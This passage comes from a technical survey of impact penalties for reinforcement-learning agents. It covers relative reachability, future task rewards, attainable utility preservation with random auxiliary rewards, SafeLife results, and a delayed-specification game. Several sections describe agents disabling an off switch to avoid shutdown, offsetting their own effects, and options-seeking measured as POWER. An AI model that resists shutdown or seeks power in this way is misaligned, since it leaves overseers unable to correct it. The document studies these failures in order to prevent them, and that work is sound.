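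| Future tasks, baseline, learned | 0.05 ± 0.01 | 0.12 ± 0.05 | 0.22 ± 0.06 | 0.53 ± 0.09 | 1.04 ± 0.12 |

As the theory predicts, the exact agent took the sushi every time without the baseline and never took it with the baseline. Each exact agent also converged to the optimal policy for its reward, so these rows show what the reward itself encourages. The reversibility agent's 0 on Sushi is less impressive, because the belt moves whatever the agent does. The agent can never return to the starting state, so its bonus is always 0 and it gains nothing by interfering. In Box and Soko-coin it did no better than an agent with no added reward, because it lost the whole bonus however it completed the task.

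The learned agents were less reliable than the exact ones. The baseline cut their interference from 0.64 to 0.05 acts per episode, but they still broke the vase in about one episode in eight and caused 1.04 side effects in the largest world, about a third as many as an agent without the bonus. The exact agents caused no side effects in the worlds where they could run, so the problem is probably the approximation, not the definition. The last two rows match outside Sushi because only the agent makes anything move in those worlds, so the filter has almost nothing to remove.

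These are toy problems, as the reviewers of Krakovna and colleagues' paper noted. They are also the easiest setting for this method, because nothing happens by chance and the agent can choose an action that does nothing.

### Doors, belts and the starting point of the baseline

The experiments also don't settle when the agent in the baseline should start doing nothing. The future task method runs the baseline from the beginning of the episode. The stepwise inaction baseline, which AUP uses, restarts from the agent's previous state at every step. Krakovna preferred this version in the 2018 paper on relative reachability, but by 2020 she had changed her mind because of delayed effects.

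Suppose a robot must open the front door to go to the store, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The robot should close the door behind it. With the stepwise baseline, the robot receives a penalty for opening the door, provided the method also runs both states forward, because the run with an open door ends with a broken vase. But it receives this penalty whether or not it closes the door later. At the next step, the comparison starts from a house with an open door, where doing nothing breaks the vase anyway. Leaving the door open therefore adds no penalty, and closing it only takes time. If the baseline instead runs from the start, the reference agent is still at home with the door closed and the vase intact, so the robot has a reason to close the door.

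*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives a more serious case. A car must accelerate to get anywhere, but if it does nothing after that, it runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. The stepwise baseline penalizes the car for this only when it accelerates, so it gives the car no reason to brake afterwards. It would probably even penalize braking, because braking departs from the new default.

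Closing the door and braking are both forms of offsetting, in which the agent undoes effects of its own earlier actions. Offsetting had looked like a fault in the 2018 paper's example, where the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt and then puts it back to be smashed. A baseline that runs from the start still produces this behavior. In the baseline world the vase has fallen and broken, so every goal that includes a broken vase is immediately within reach. If the robot would need three steps to break the intact vase, such a goal is worth only 0.73 to it when $\gamma=0.9$, instead of 1. The robot breaks the vase to avoid even this small loss, because it has already collected its reward and loses nothing by doing so.

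Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two cases by whether the effect is part of the task. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the store, while saving the vase was the goal. The baseline can't capture this distinction, so they leave it to the specified reward, which the agent should receive in every state where the vase is whole and not just once for the rescue. Krakovna argued on AXRP that the one-time reward was badly designed anyway. In her first version of the vase environment, the agent kept putting the vase on the belt and taking it off again to collect more reward.

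Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this fix. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent pursue the finished state regardless of other damage. Many tasks have no finished state and give reward gradually. An agent that keeps receiving reward after the job is done has a reason to resist being switched off. Filan added that people often want a task done for consequences nobody could list. If an agent finds a cure for cancer, the patients live longer and do many things that would not have happened in the baseline world, and a designer can hardly write a reward for each of them. Krakovna had no good answer to this objection.

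There are two other proposals for telling good offsetting from bad. Vika suggests restarting the baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. The rescued vase then becomes part of the default, but the open door does not, because the robot gets no reward for opening it. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements, and the method still has to simulate what happens next at each restart to catch delayed damage. Lindner and colleagues would use a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would leave the effects of reaching the goal in place and could undo its other effects. They think this can work for tasks with a definite goal state if such a graph is available, but they don't settle how to handle other tasks.

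The stepwise baseline is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it penalizes each action only once and never penalizes inaction. Both are advantages, but the first is also why the agent leaves the door open. A designer also can't simply use a stepwise baseline in the future task reward, because the baseline state would then depend on the agent's own previous actions. The agent would gain control over the first term in the equation that links the reward to relative reachability. By taking the sushi off the belt, it would improve every later baseline and raise its bonus.

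### What counts as doing nothing

One reviewer of the future task paper objected that doing nothing is a poor standard for an autonomous car, which would never get anywhere. Krakovna and colleagues reply in the paper that the baseline represents what happens by default and need not be safe or useful. They use it to filter out events the agent didn't cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly describes the baseline in the wider literature as a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard of performance.

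That answers the reviewer's point about usefulness but not the problem of safety. Lindner and colleagues note that even a baseline that runs from the start can be dangerous if the agent takes over a car that a person is already driving, because the car will crash if the agent does nothing. They also object to running the world forward under inaction to find delayed effects. An agent judged this way may jump but can't plan its landing, because the forward run assumes that it does nothing after takeoff. They would instead run the world forward under the agent's actual policy. In the comments on Vika's post, Alex Turner, the AUP paper's lead author, suggested training a "dumber" policy to stand in for inaction, which might at least keep a car on the road.

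Krakovna pointed out on AXRP that a baseline that starts at the beginning also becomes less relevant over time, because an agent that has worked for years is still comparing the present with a world in which it never acted. Naiff and Goel see a danger in this because people may have built their plans around a change made long ago, and reversing it could hurt them badly, whereas undoing a change made a minute ago is usually harmless. They suggest a compromise in which the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead and compares its plan with inaction over that window only. The agent would then close the door behind it, but the method would miss any damage that appears after the window ends.

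Even a perfect baseline would not determine which deviations are bad. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, the controller of a chemical plant is penalized for the mass of waste it releases relative to an idle plant. It would prefer a reaction that releases a little poison to one that releases a lot of oxygen.

The most serious objection to the filter comes from Schimpf and Fluri, who consider a terrible default future. Suppose somebody else will build a second, hostile AI that wrecks the world unless the agent acts. In the simulated baseline this happens, and the reference agent can no longer reach any state worth having. The minimum of any value and zero is zero, so the future task reward disappears even if the real agent has prevented the disaster. From then on, only the incomplete specified reward guides the agent. With a uniform $F$ over complete states, the outcome could be slightly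 worse than they describe. States of the wrecked world still count as possible goals, and the reference agent is well placed to reach them, so the remaining bonus would reward the real agent for being able to reach them too.

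## Random rewards in place of unknown preferences

The future task reward treats every later task as a state to reach. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) can use any reward function, even a meaningless one. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) gave an agent 30 reward functions made of random numbers and penalized it for changing how well it could pursue them. The agent avoided side effects that nobody had described to it.

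### How the penalty works

Besides the specified reward $R$, the agent has a finite set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$. It never pursues them, but for each one it learns the action value $Q_i(s,a)$, which is how much of that reward it could collect if it took action $a$ now and then did its best for $R_i$ alone. This is the "attainable utility" in the name. Let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty adds up how far an action moves these values, compared with doing nothing at that moment:

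$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

The size of the numbers in an auxiliary reward is arbitrary. Multiplying them all by ten would multiply the penalty by ten without changing anything in the world, so the method divides by a scaling term:

$$\text{Scale}(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}Q_i(s,\varnothing),\qquad R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}.$$

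This scale works only if the auxiliary rewards are positive. Otherwise, the designer can divide by the penalty for some mild action instead. The weight $\lambda$ serves the same purpose as $\beta$ in the other methods, and Turner and colleagues loosely interpret it as how wrong the designer suspects the specified reward is.

In an example world with three states and $\gamma=0.9$, a robot can stand in front of a whole vase, stand to one side of it, or stand among the pieces after breaking it. It can move freely between the front and the side, but it can't leave the pieces. Each auxiliary reward assigns each state a number, which the robot would receive at every step it spent there. The table gives the attainable values for a robot in front of the vase.

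| Auxiliary reward for front, side, pieces | Do nothing | Step aside | Break the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 | 7.67 | 8.30 | 3.80 |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.8 | 7.43 | 6.83 | 7.70 |
| 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 7.00 | 6.91 | 5.20 |
| **Total change from doing nothing** | **0** | **1.32** | **5.94** |

In the top row, the best plan is to go to the side and stay there, which is worth $0.9/(1-0.9)=9$ on arrival. Stepping aside now is worth $0.2+0.9\times 9=8.30$, and waiting one step first is worth $0.2+0.9\times 8.30=7.67$. Breaking the vase is worth only $0.2+0.9\times 4=3.80$, because the robot then gets 0.4 per step forever.

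The scale is the sum of the "do nothing" column, 22.10. The scaled penalty is 0.06 for stepping aside and 0.27 for breaking the vase. With $\lambda=0.67$, these penalties reduce the robot's reward by 0.04 and 0.18, respectively.

Even the harmless step is penalized, because it takes the robot nearer to some rewards and further from others. But *Avoiding side effects in complex environments* proves a limit on this penalty. If the auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can undo a move in one step, the move changes the value of the agent's position by at most 1 for any of them. The values can be as high as $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 in this example and 250 with the $\gamma=0.996$ that Turner and colleagues used. With a high $\gamma$, the penalty for ordinary movement is therefore small compared with the penalty for permanent loss.

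The agent learns the auxiliary values while it learns to act, so its own reward changes during training. Turner and colleagues prove that Q-learning still converges with probability 1 if there are finitely many states and actions and the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates hold. Each auxiliary reward is fixed, so ordinary Q-learning finds its values. The penalty is a finite sum computed from these values, so it converges too, as does its ratio to the scale if the scale stays positive. The agent's reward function then barely changes, so Q-learning converges on it as well. The theorem guarantees that the agent will eventually learn the behavior the AUP reward favors, but not that this behavior is safe.

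### Why gains count as well as losses

The middle row of the table adds 0.27 to the penalty for breaking the vase, even though breaking it makes the reward in that row easier to collect. This seems odd, because people don't object to an agent becoming better able to do what they want.

Turner and colleagues penalize gains in attainable auxiliary reward as well as losses, so that the agent has a reason to accept shutdown. Suppose the designers are about to switch the agent off. An agent that is off can't collect any auxiliary reward, so doing nothing leads to values of zero, and escaping shutdown raises nearly all of them. If only losses counted, the agent could escape without penalty. It would stay able to serve a corrected reward, but the designers might no longer be able to correct it. Using the absolute value of the change penalizes the escape. It also gives the agent a large penalty for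 switching itself off when nobody else is about to, because doing so would destroy all its attainable values.

However, the penalty also discourages useful gains. A robot that picks up a tool for its job becomes better at many other things, and is penalized for that. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that, while doing something else, finds a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air with no drawbacks. People would want it to go ahead, but an impact penalty favors leaving the air unchanged.

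### The argument for random rewards

Turner and colleagues assume that the true reward is unknown, so the agent can't protect it directly. They suppose that the attainable values of many reward functions rise and fall together, because they all depend on the same agent in the same world. They give the example of someone who goes hiking and so can't get to the airport as quickly, even though hiking and flying are unrelated. If this pattern holds generally, an action that barely changes the attainable values of a random sample of rewards has probably not changed that of the true reward much either.

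The random rewards contain no information about what people want. One of the three in the table gives its highest reward for standing in the pieces of a broken vase, and the method has no basis for rejecting it. An agent that estimated human preferences by averaging such rewards would seek whichever states happened to get high numbers. The AUP agent uses the random rewards only to detect changes in what it could do, and they represent the designer's ignorance of human preferences. RLSP updates its posterior when the agent sees evidence about people, but AUP's random rewards stay the same however long the agent watches them.

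The argument also concerns only how well the agent *could* optimize the true reward. Turner and colleagues imagine a repeated game in which the designers see the agent make a mistake, correct its reward, and let it try again. A factory robot that has smashed the expensive equipment can't make good use of the correction. AUP is meant to keep corrections worthwhile. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) later derived a similar trade-off from a formal game in which the agent learns the true reward after a delay.

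### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, each built around one possible mistake:

- **Options:** the short route to the goal jams a crate in a corner.
- **Damage:** a person paces across the route, and the agent can bump into them.
- **Correction:** the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off switch.
- **Offset:** the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and can then put it back.
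- **Interference:** a pallet is moving toward a person, and the agent can block it.

The agent earned 1 for completing the task. If it made the mistake, the researchers deducted 2 from a score it couldn't see. In Correction, the agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is an unfinished task.

By default, each trial drew 30 new auxiliary rewards, each of which gave every state a random number between 0 and 1. The agents learned the attainable values over 6,000 episodes, exploring at random for the first 4,000. A *model-free* version acted directly on what it had learned. The other AUP agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. They judged an action by comparing "act, then wait" with "just wait" over all nine steps. Some of them differed from full AUP in one design choice.

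| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, planning | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, model-free | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
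| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The model-free agent failed Correction because its penalty compares disabling the switch now with disabling it a moment later. $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ is the value of doing nothing for *one step* and then pursuing $R_i$ as well as possible, and the best way to pursue nearly any $R_i$ is to disable the switch at the next step. For an auxiliary reward that pays 1 for every step the agent stays on, Turner and colleagues calculate a penalty of 1. A comparison with actual shutdown would give $1/(1-\gamma)=250$. The planning agent gets the larger penalty because it simulates waiting long enough for the shutdown to happen. This fix requires a model that can predict the shutdown.

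The table is better evidence for the design choices than for random rewards. Relative reachability failed two levels, but it used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five with AUP's choices. Krakovna and colleagues compared the two deviation measures more directly in a later version of their relative reachability paper, running both with each baseline. Both measures gave the same pattern of results in the Sushi and Box worlds, and both also passed the Vase world with the stepwise baseline.

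The groups' results differ in one case. With the starting state baseline, Turner and colleagues' agent disabled the off switch, while all of Krakovna and colleagues' agents left it alone. The weight on the penalty may explain the difference. Krakovna and colleagues tuned theirs separately for each environment and tried values up to 300. Turner and colleagues' agent also left the switch alone once $\lambda$ was above 1.

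In the other levels, a $\lambda$ above 1 is useless for any task that ends the episode. The agent can't collect auxiliary reward after the episode ends, so finishing incurs a penalty of $\lambda$. The net reward for finishing is therefore $1-\lambda$, which is negative when $\lambda > 1$. Very small values of $\lambda$ don't prevent the side effects.

The most relevant result for random rewards comes from the Options level, where the model-free agent needed only five of them. Turner and colleagues argue that if attainable values were unrelated, it would take an enormous number of random draws to find a reward resembling "don't have side effects". That seems right for this level, but the level has only dozens of states, and jamming the crate cuts off a good share of them. With so few states, almost any reward function will lose some attainable value when the crate is jammed.

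### What happens in a very large world

Rewards drawn independently for each state become less sensitive as the world grows. Suppose $\gamma$ is so close to 1 that travel time hardly matters, and the agent can stay wherever it goes. The attainable value of a random reward then depends only on the highest number among the states the agent can reach. With $m$ reachable states and numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the highest is on average $m/(m+1)$. An action that cuts off half the states lowers this to $m/(m+2)$, which is a relative loss of

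$$1-\frac{m/(m+2)}{m/(m+1)}=\frac{1}{m+2}.$$

With 40 states the loss is about 2.4%, and with 1,000 it is about 0.1%. With a billion it is practically zero, because the remaining half still contains a state with a number very close to 1. Relative reachability would be one half in all three cases, since it counts each state separately and the states that remain reachable don't make up for those that are lost.

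At $\gamma=0.996$, a two-step detour reduces the reward for reaching the goal by about 0.8%, and the extra moves take off a little more. With $\lambda=0.67$, the penalty for the irreversible shortcut is about 1.6% in the 40-state world, so the detour is probably worth taking. In the 1,000-state world the penalty is below 0.1%, and the agent takes the shortcut. Drawing more random rewards doesn't help, because the average penalty is small. Raising $\lambda$ above 1 stops the agent from finishing. Lowering $\gamma$ makes distant substitutes matter less, but Turner and colleagues found that low values substantially penalize the agent just for moving around. Shutdown would still count in full, because it takes away every state at once. So this form of AUP could protect the off switch in a large world and still let the agent break the vase.

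Such rewards are also very hard to learn, because the agent can't use one state's reward to predict the reward of a neighboring state. For this reason, *Avoiding side effects in complex environments*, which applied AUP to a much larger world, generated its auxiliary reward differently.

### SafeLife

The larger world was SafeLife, a test suite that Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). It puts an agent inside Conway's Game of Life, where each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbors are alive, and a small disturbance can spread into chaos. SafeLife levels have billions of possible states. The agent can move around, and can create or destroy cells next to it. It can also disrupt a moving pattern just by coming close, because cells beside it stop changing.

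The specified reward does not depend on green cells. The side-effect score measures how far these cells would have to move to turn their arrangement at the end of an episode into the one that would have arisen without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4 to the score.

To make the auxiliary reward, the researchers let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and collected pictures of the game. They used these to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each picture and then tries to reconstruct it. This one compressed each picture to a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward, and nobody chose what it should measure. They trained a second network for a million steps to estimate how much of this reward the agent could attain. The agent then trained for 3.9 million steps on the specified reward minus the AUP penalty, while $\lambda$ rose from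 0.001 to 0.1. The penalty used the one-step comparison that had failed in Correction, with no scaling term and no model of the future. The side-effect score doesn't test shutdown, so the study doesn't show whether that failure carries over.

The agents faced four tasks. In the three "append" tasks, they had to build gray patterns in marked places, and in "prune-still-easy" they had to remove red cells. Only "append-spawn" had sources that kept producing new yellow cells at random. The researchers compared AUP with PPO and DQN, two standard learning algorithms, without a penalty. They also tried a *naive* penalty on every cell that differed from the start, and a variant of AUP whose auxiliary reward was a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken picture. They trained each agent on sets of eight random levels and scored it on the same levels.

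| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | Naive penalty compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 28% | higher | similar side effects, less reward |
| prune-still-easy | about 75% | similar | fewer side effects, less reward |
| append-still | 63% | lower | fewer side effects, less reward |
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

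AUP did worst on append-still, which has more green cells than the easy version. It earned less reward than either algorithm without a penalty, and its side-effect score was still nearly two thirds of PPO's. Its episodes there lasted about 780 steps on average, compared with 472 for PPO. The naive penalty led to fewer side effects than AUP in two tasks, but those tasks favor it because nothing in them moves by itself, so the difference from the starting state, which it penalizes, is almost the same as the side-effect score. In append-spawn, where the world changes without the agent, the naive agent wandered and achieved nothing.

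These are good results for a penalty that contains no information about green cells, but they depend a lot on which levels were drawn. On append-still-easy, AUP's default configuration had 28% of PPO's side effects in the main comparison, but just over half in a separate run over many settings. The researchers tuned their settings only on this task. Side effects tended to increase with the number of different levels in training, although even AUP's worst configuration had fewer than PPO each time.

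It's less clear that AUP worked for the reason the argument gives. If a random reward acts as a sample from many correlated ones, more samples should give a better estimate. Adding auxiliary rewards did help in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife four or eight did worse than one, and the researchers could not explain it. The autoencoder's output also carries information about the environment, though none about people, because it has to capture how the pictures differ. The random weighted sum of pixels is closer to an uninformative reward. With it, AUP cut side effects by 48% on append-spawn but only slightly on the other tasks, and on prune-still-easy it did no better than PPO. The researchers also suspect that the penalty sometimes helped the agent learn its task, a benefit unrelated to protecting the true reward, since AUP learned faster than PPO once its training on the penalized reward began.

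My reading of the two studies would be too generous if it took them as one growing body of evidence for random rewards.

The gridworld rewards were chosen independently of everything else, and they worked because the gridworlds were small enough that this didn't matter. The SafeLife reward was a learned summary of what the agent saw.

### Harms that leave the agent's abilities alone

That difference matters for the argument's other weak point, that people care about things that don't affect what the agent can do. Independent random rewards over complete states cover anything the state records, even if the signal is faint, while a reward computed from the agent's observations covers only what those observations show and the encoder keeps. *Avoiding side effects in complex environments* acknowledges that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary values don't reflect. One example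 would be a factory robot venting fumes over a faraway town.

The penalty depends on what the state records. In the Damage level, the person disappears from the grid when the agent bumps into them. This changes the state permanently, so the auxiliary values shift. If the person were hurt but kept pacing, and the state didn't record the injury, the penalty would be the same whether the agent hurt them or walked past at the same moment.

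Like *Be Considerate*, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that these methods protect the agent's own options. It proposes letting the agent pursue its own objective only within a constraint on harm to others. But someone then has to specify what counts as harm, and random rewards were meant to avoid the need for that.

A designer could also keep AUP and choose better auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using the values it learned as the auxiliary set for a more ambitious job. AUP would then penalize the agent for breaking vases or making a mess, without anyone listing each possible accident. Lindner and colleagues point out that the designer would again be trying to write down what people value across all states, and could again get it wrong. Another option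 is to take the auxiliary rewards from inferred preferences.

### Language-model agents

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of random auxiliary rewards in a language-model agent, and SafeLife still seems to be the largest setting in which anyone has tried AUP. According to Kovalenko and Redchych, researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents at evaluation time. ToolEmu, for example, has a language model imitate the real tools, so researchers can see risky actions without their consequences. Other systems guard the agent while it runs. Progent gives each tool call only the privileges it needs, and POLAR blocks calls that are hard to reverse. POLAR's aim is close to that of the older reachability penalties, but none of these systems measures attainable values.

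An AUP penalty would probably discourage some of the damage these agents do, such as deleting the only copy of a file, because the agent could then no longer do anything that needs the file. But *Task Success Is Not Enough* also counts contacting an unintended recipient as a side effect, and found the most violations, 38.8%, in tasks with ambiguous requests. Suppose a user asks an agent to email Anna, and the address book has two Annas. Emailing either one changes the agent's future abilities by about the same tiny amount, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to choose the right Anna or to ask which one the user meant.

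## Acting before the true reward is revealed

Impact penalties and future task bonuses rest on the hope that an agent that keeps its options open will be easier to correct later. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner and colleagues formulate this idea mathematically. Their agent starts with only a probability distribution over what people might want, and someone later tells it the true reward. They work out how the agent should act until then.

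### The delayed specification game

In an *assistance game*, a human and an artificial assistant share one reward function, but only the human knows what it is. Turner and colleagues use a very simple version. The true reward $R$ is a random draw from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that the agent knows. ($\mathcal{D}$ is not the $D(s)$ in the future task reward.) Both players see the complete state of the world. The human does nothing until a random time $t$ and then states the whole reward function in a single message. The message doesn't affect the world, and its timing doesn't depend on the agent's actions. Before it arrives, the agent learns nothing about $R$.

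In other assistance games, the assistant can learn gradually. For example, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) studies an assistant that observes the human's actions over many rounds. Turner and colleagues admit that their silent human is simplistic, but they think many real situations have this form. A driver with no passenger can wait where the likely next customers are easy to reach, and a restaurant can prepare for a range of orders before anyone sits down.

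Once the message arrives, the agent only has to follow the best policy for $R$. It still has to choose how to behave before then, and Turner and colleagues call this earlier behavior the *prefix policy*.

### How the value splits in two

If the message arrives at step $t$, the agent's total discounted reward is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i R(s_i)+\gamma^t V_R^*(s_t).$$

The agent doesn't know $R$, so it has to average this over $\mathcal{D}$. Before step $t$ it takes the same path whatever $R$ is, and each reward $R(s_i)$ averages out to the mean reward $\bar R(s_i)$. From step $t$ on, the agent knows $R$ and can do its best for that particular reward. The value of a prefix policy is therefore

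$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i \bar R(s_i)+\gamma^t V_{\mathcal D}^*(s_t)\Big],\qquad V_{\mathcal D}^*(s)=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V_R^*(s)\big].$$

The first term measures how well a single course of action does on average across all possible rewards. The second averages the best result for each reward separately, which is usually higher.

Suppose a robot has enough hot water for one drink, and a person is equally likely to want tea or coffee. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so making tea immediately is worth 0.5 on average. If the robot waits for the order, it will make the right drink, but later. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.95$ and a 10% chance of an order at each step, waiting is worth 0.66, so the robot should wait. With a 4% chance, waiting is worth only 0.43, and the robot should guess.

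Turner and colleagues write the second term using *POWER*, a measure of an agent's ability to achieve many different goals. The definition comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V_R^*(s)-R(s)\big].$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer change. The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the measure from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

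With this measure, and with everything multiplied by $1-\gamma$, the main theorem says that the value of a prefix policy is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i\bar R(s_i)\Big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{t+1}\,\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s_t,\gamma)\big].$$

The first sum now runs to $t$ because POWER omits the reward at step $t$. If the message never comes, only the mean reward matters. If it comes immediately, the agent never uses the prefix policy, so any prefix policy is optimal.

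POWER always depends on $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ gives reward only for being switched off, the state with the most POWER is the one where the agent is off.

### A constant chance of being told

The theorem is easier to use if the message has the same probability $p$ of arriving at every step, which makes the average wait $1/p$ steps. Turner and colleagues recommend this distribution for designers who know only the average wait, because it adds the fewest assumptions. However long the agent has already waited, it expects to wait another $1/p$ steps, so its best action depends only on the current state.

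The agent is still uninformed at step $i$ with probability $(1-p)^i$, so the mean reward there has weight $(1-p)^i\gamma^i$. The message arrives exactly at step $i$ with probability $(1-p)^{i-1}p$, so $V_{\mathcal D}^*(s_i)$ has weight $(1-p)^{i-1}p\,\gamma^i$. Multiplying both by $1-p$ doesn't change which policy is best, and it gives them the common factor $\big((1-p)\gamma\big)^i$. The agent should therefore act as if it had an ordinary reward function,

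$$R'(s)=(1-p)\,\bar R(s)+p\,V_{\mathcal D}^*(s),$$

with the discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$. This turns a problem with a hidden reward, a kind that is in general extremely hard to solve, into an ordinary Markov decision process. The agent still needs the optimal value of each reward in $\mathcal{D}$, however, and computing those exactly is practical only in small worlds.

Take $p=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.95$, so that the new discount factor is 0.855. Suppose an action brings a one-time gain of $g$ in mean reward but lowers $V_{\mathcal D}^*$ by $L$ permanently, starting at the same step. The gain adds $0.9g$. The loss costs $0.1L$ at every step, which adds up to

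$$\frac{0.1L}{1-0.855}\approx 0.69L.$$

The action is worthwhile only if $0.9g>0.69L$, or $g$ is more than about $0.77L$.

Suppose the robot gains 0.14 by walking through the vase, but loses 1 by breaking it if the true reward involves the vase. If a quarter of the rewards in $\mathcal{D}$ involve the vase, $L$ is 0.25 and the robot would need a gain of 0.19 to justify breaking it, so it walks around. If only a tenth do, a gain of 0.08 is enough, and the robot breaks the vase. The designer doesn't have to know that vases matter, but $\mathcal{D}$ has to put enough probability on rewards that involve them.

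The threshold also depends on how soon people will correct the agent. With $p=0.5$ the gain has to exceed $1.9L$, and with $p=0.01$ only $0.17L$. So the agent is *less* careful when correction is further away, because in this model keeping options open helps only once the agent knows which of them to use, and a distant benefit has little weight. People might instead want more caution from an agent that they can't correct soon.

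### The two earlier methods as special cases

The future task reward is approximately the case where $\mathcal{D}$ is uniform over rewards that are each given for being in a single state. Krakovna and colleagues give the current task a constant chance of ending at each step, which corresponds to $p$. But their future task is separate from the current one, whereas in the delayed specification game a single true reward applies before and after the message. They also choose the weight $\beta$ by experiment, while in the game $p$ determines how much option value counts.

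If $\mathcal{D}$ treats all states alike, as this uniform distribution does, mean reward is the same everywhere, so the first term is constant and only option value guides the agent. The same is true if each state's reward is an independent random number, as in AUP's gridworlds. An agent that knows this little has no reason to carry a box across a room unless it would have more options on the other side. Both earlier methods get the missing information about what to do from the specified reward, which replaces $\bar R$.

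In the game, that substitution makes sense if the specified reward is the average of the rewards in $\mathcal{D}$. A designer could arrange this by adding a random error with mean zero to the specified reward in every state. But errors that are independent across states are a poor model of forgetting, because a designer who forgets the vase makes the same mistake in every state where it is broken. To account for this, the designer would have to know what kinds of things people forget, or the agent would have to replace $\mathcal{D}$ with a posterior inferred from the world.

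Turner and colleagues also rewrite $R'$ in a form that resembles AUP. Let $s_i^{\varnothing}$ be the state the world would be in after $i$ steps of a fixed default policy, such as doing nothing. The agent can then maximize

$$\bar R(s_i)-\frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[V_R^*(s_i^{\varnothing})\big]-V_R^*(s_i)\Big].$$

The odds $p/(1-p)$ play the role of AUP's penalty weight $\lambda$. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, interprets $\lambda$ as these odds and concludes that AUP becomes more conservative when correction is further off. This conclusion is mistaken, because as correction moves further off, $p$ and the odds both approach 0 and the penalty disappears.

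The resemblance to AUP is only partial. The agent can't influence what would have happened under the default policy, so subtracting that value only subtracts a constant and doesn't change the agent's incentives. If some rewards in $\mathcal{D}$ need the sushi, the agent still has a reason to take it from the man in the restaurant. The expression in brackets also turns negative when the agent has more options than in the baseline, so the agent earns a bonus for gaining options, while AUP penalizes such gains. Turner and colleagues say they have not derived AUP, or any other existing method, as a solution to the game. They call choosing the baseline, and whether to count gains, "more of an art than a science".

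### Grading AUP by the game's score

The game can be used to grade a method without deriving that method. Turner and colleagues fix the correction at step 10 and give each agent a *delayed specification score*, which is the true reward it has collected by then plus the most it could still collect from its current state.

They compared an AUP agent with a plain agent that follows the optimal policy for the specified reward. The tests used two of the AUP gridworlds, Options (the crate) and Damage (the pacing person). Agents got the specified reward only for being at the goal. Episodes lasted 20 steps and, unlike in the original tests, didn't end when the agent reached the goal. The AUP agent had 20 random auxiliary rewards and a penalty weight of 0.01.

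The researchers scored both agents on 1,000 new random rewards. They also scored them on a hand-written true reward, which gives 1 for being at the goal and $-2$ for the side effect, and on that reward with its signs reversed. Neither agent saw any of these rewards. The table shows the AUP agent's score minus the plain agent's.

| Held-out true reward | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Random: share of draws with AUP ahead | 78% | 49% |
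| Random: mean difference | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Random: median difference | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Hand-written | 472 | 495 |
| Hand-written, signs reversed | −2 | −20 |

The Options result supports the argument for random auxiliary rewards. An agent that protected its ability to pursue 20 random rewards usually stayed better able to pursue others it had never seen. The benefit is modest compared with the maximum, which is 250 at $\gamma=0.996$. The new rewards came from the same distribution as the auxiliary ones, so this part of the test doesn't show that the protection extends to more human-like rewards.

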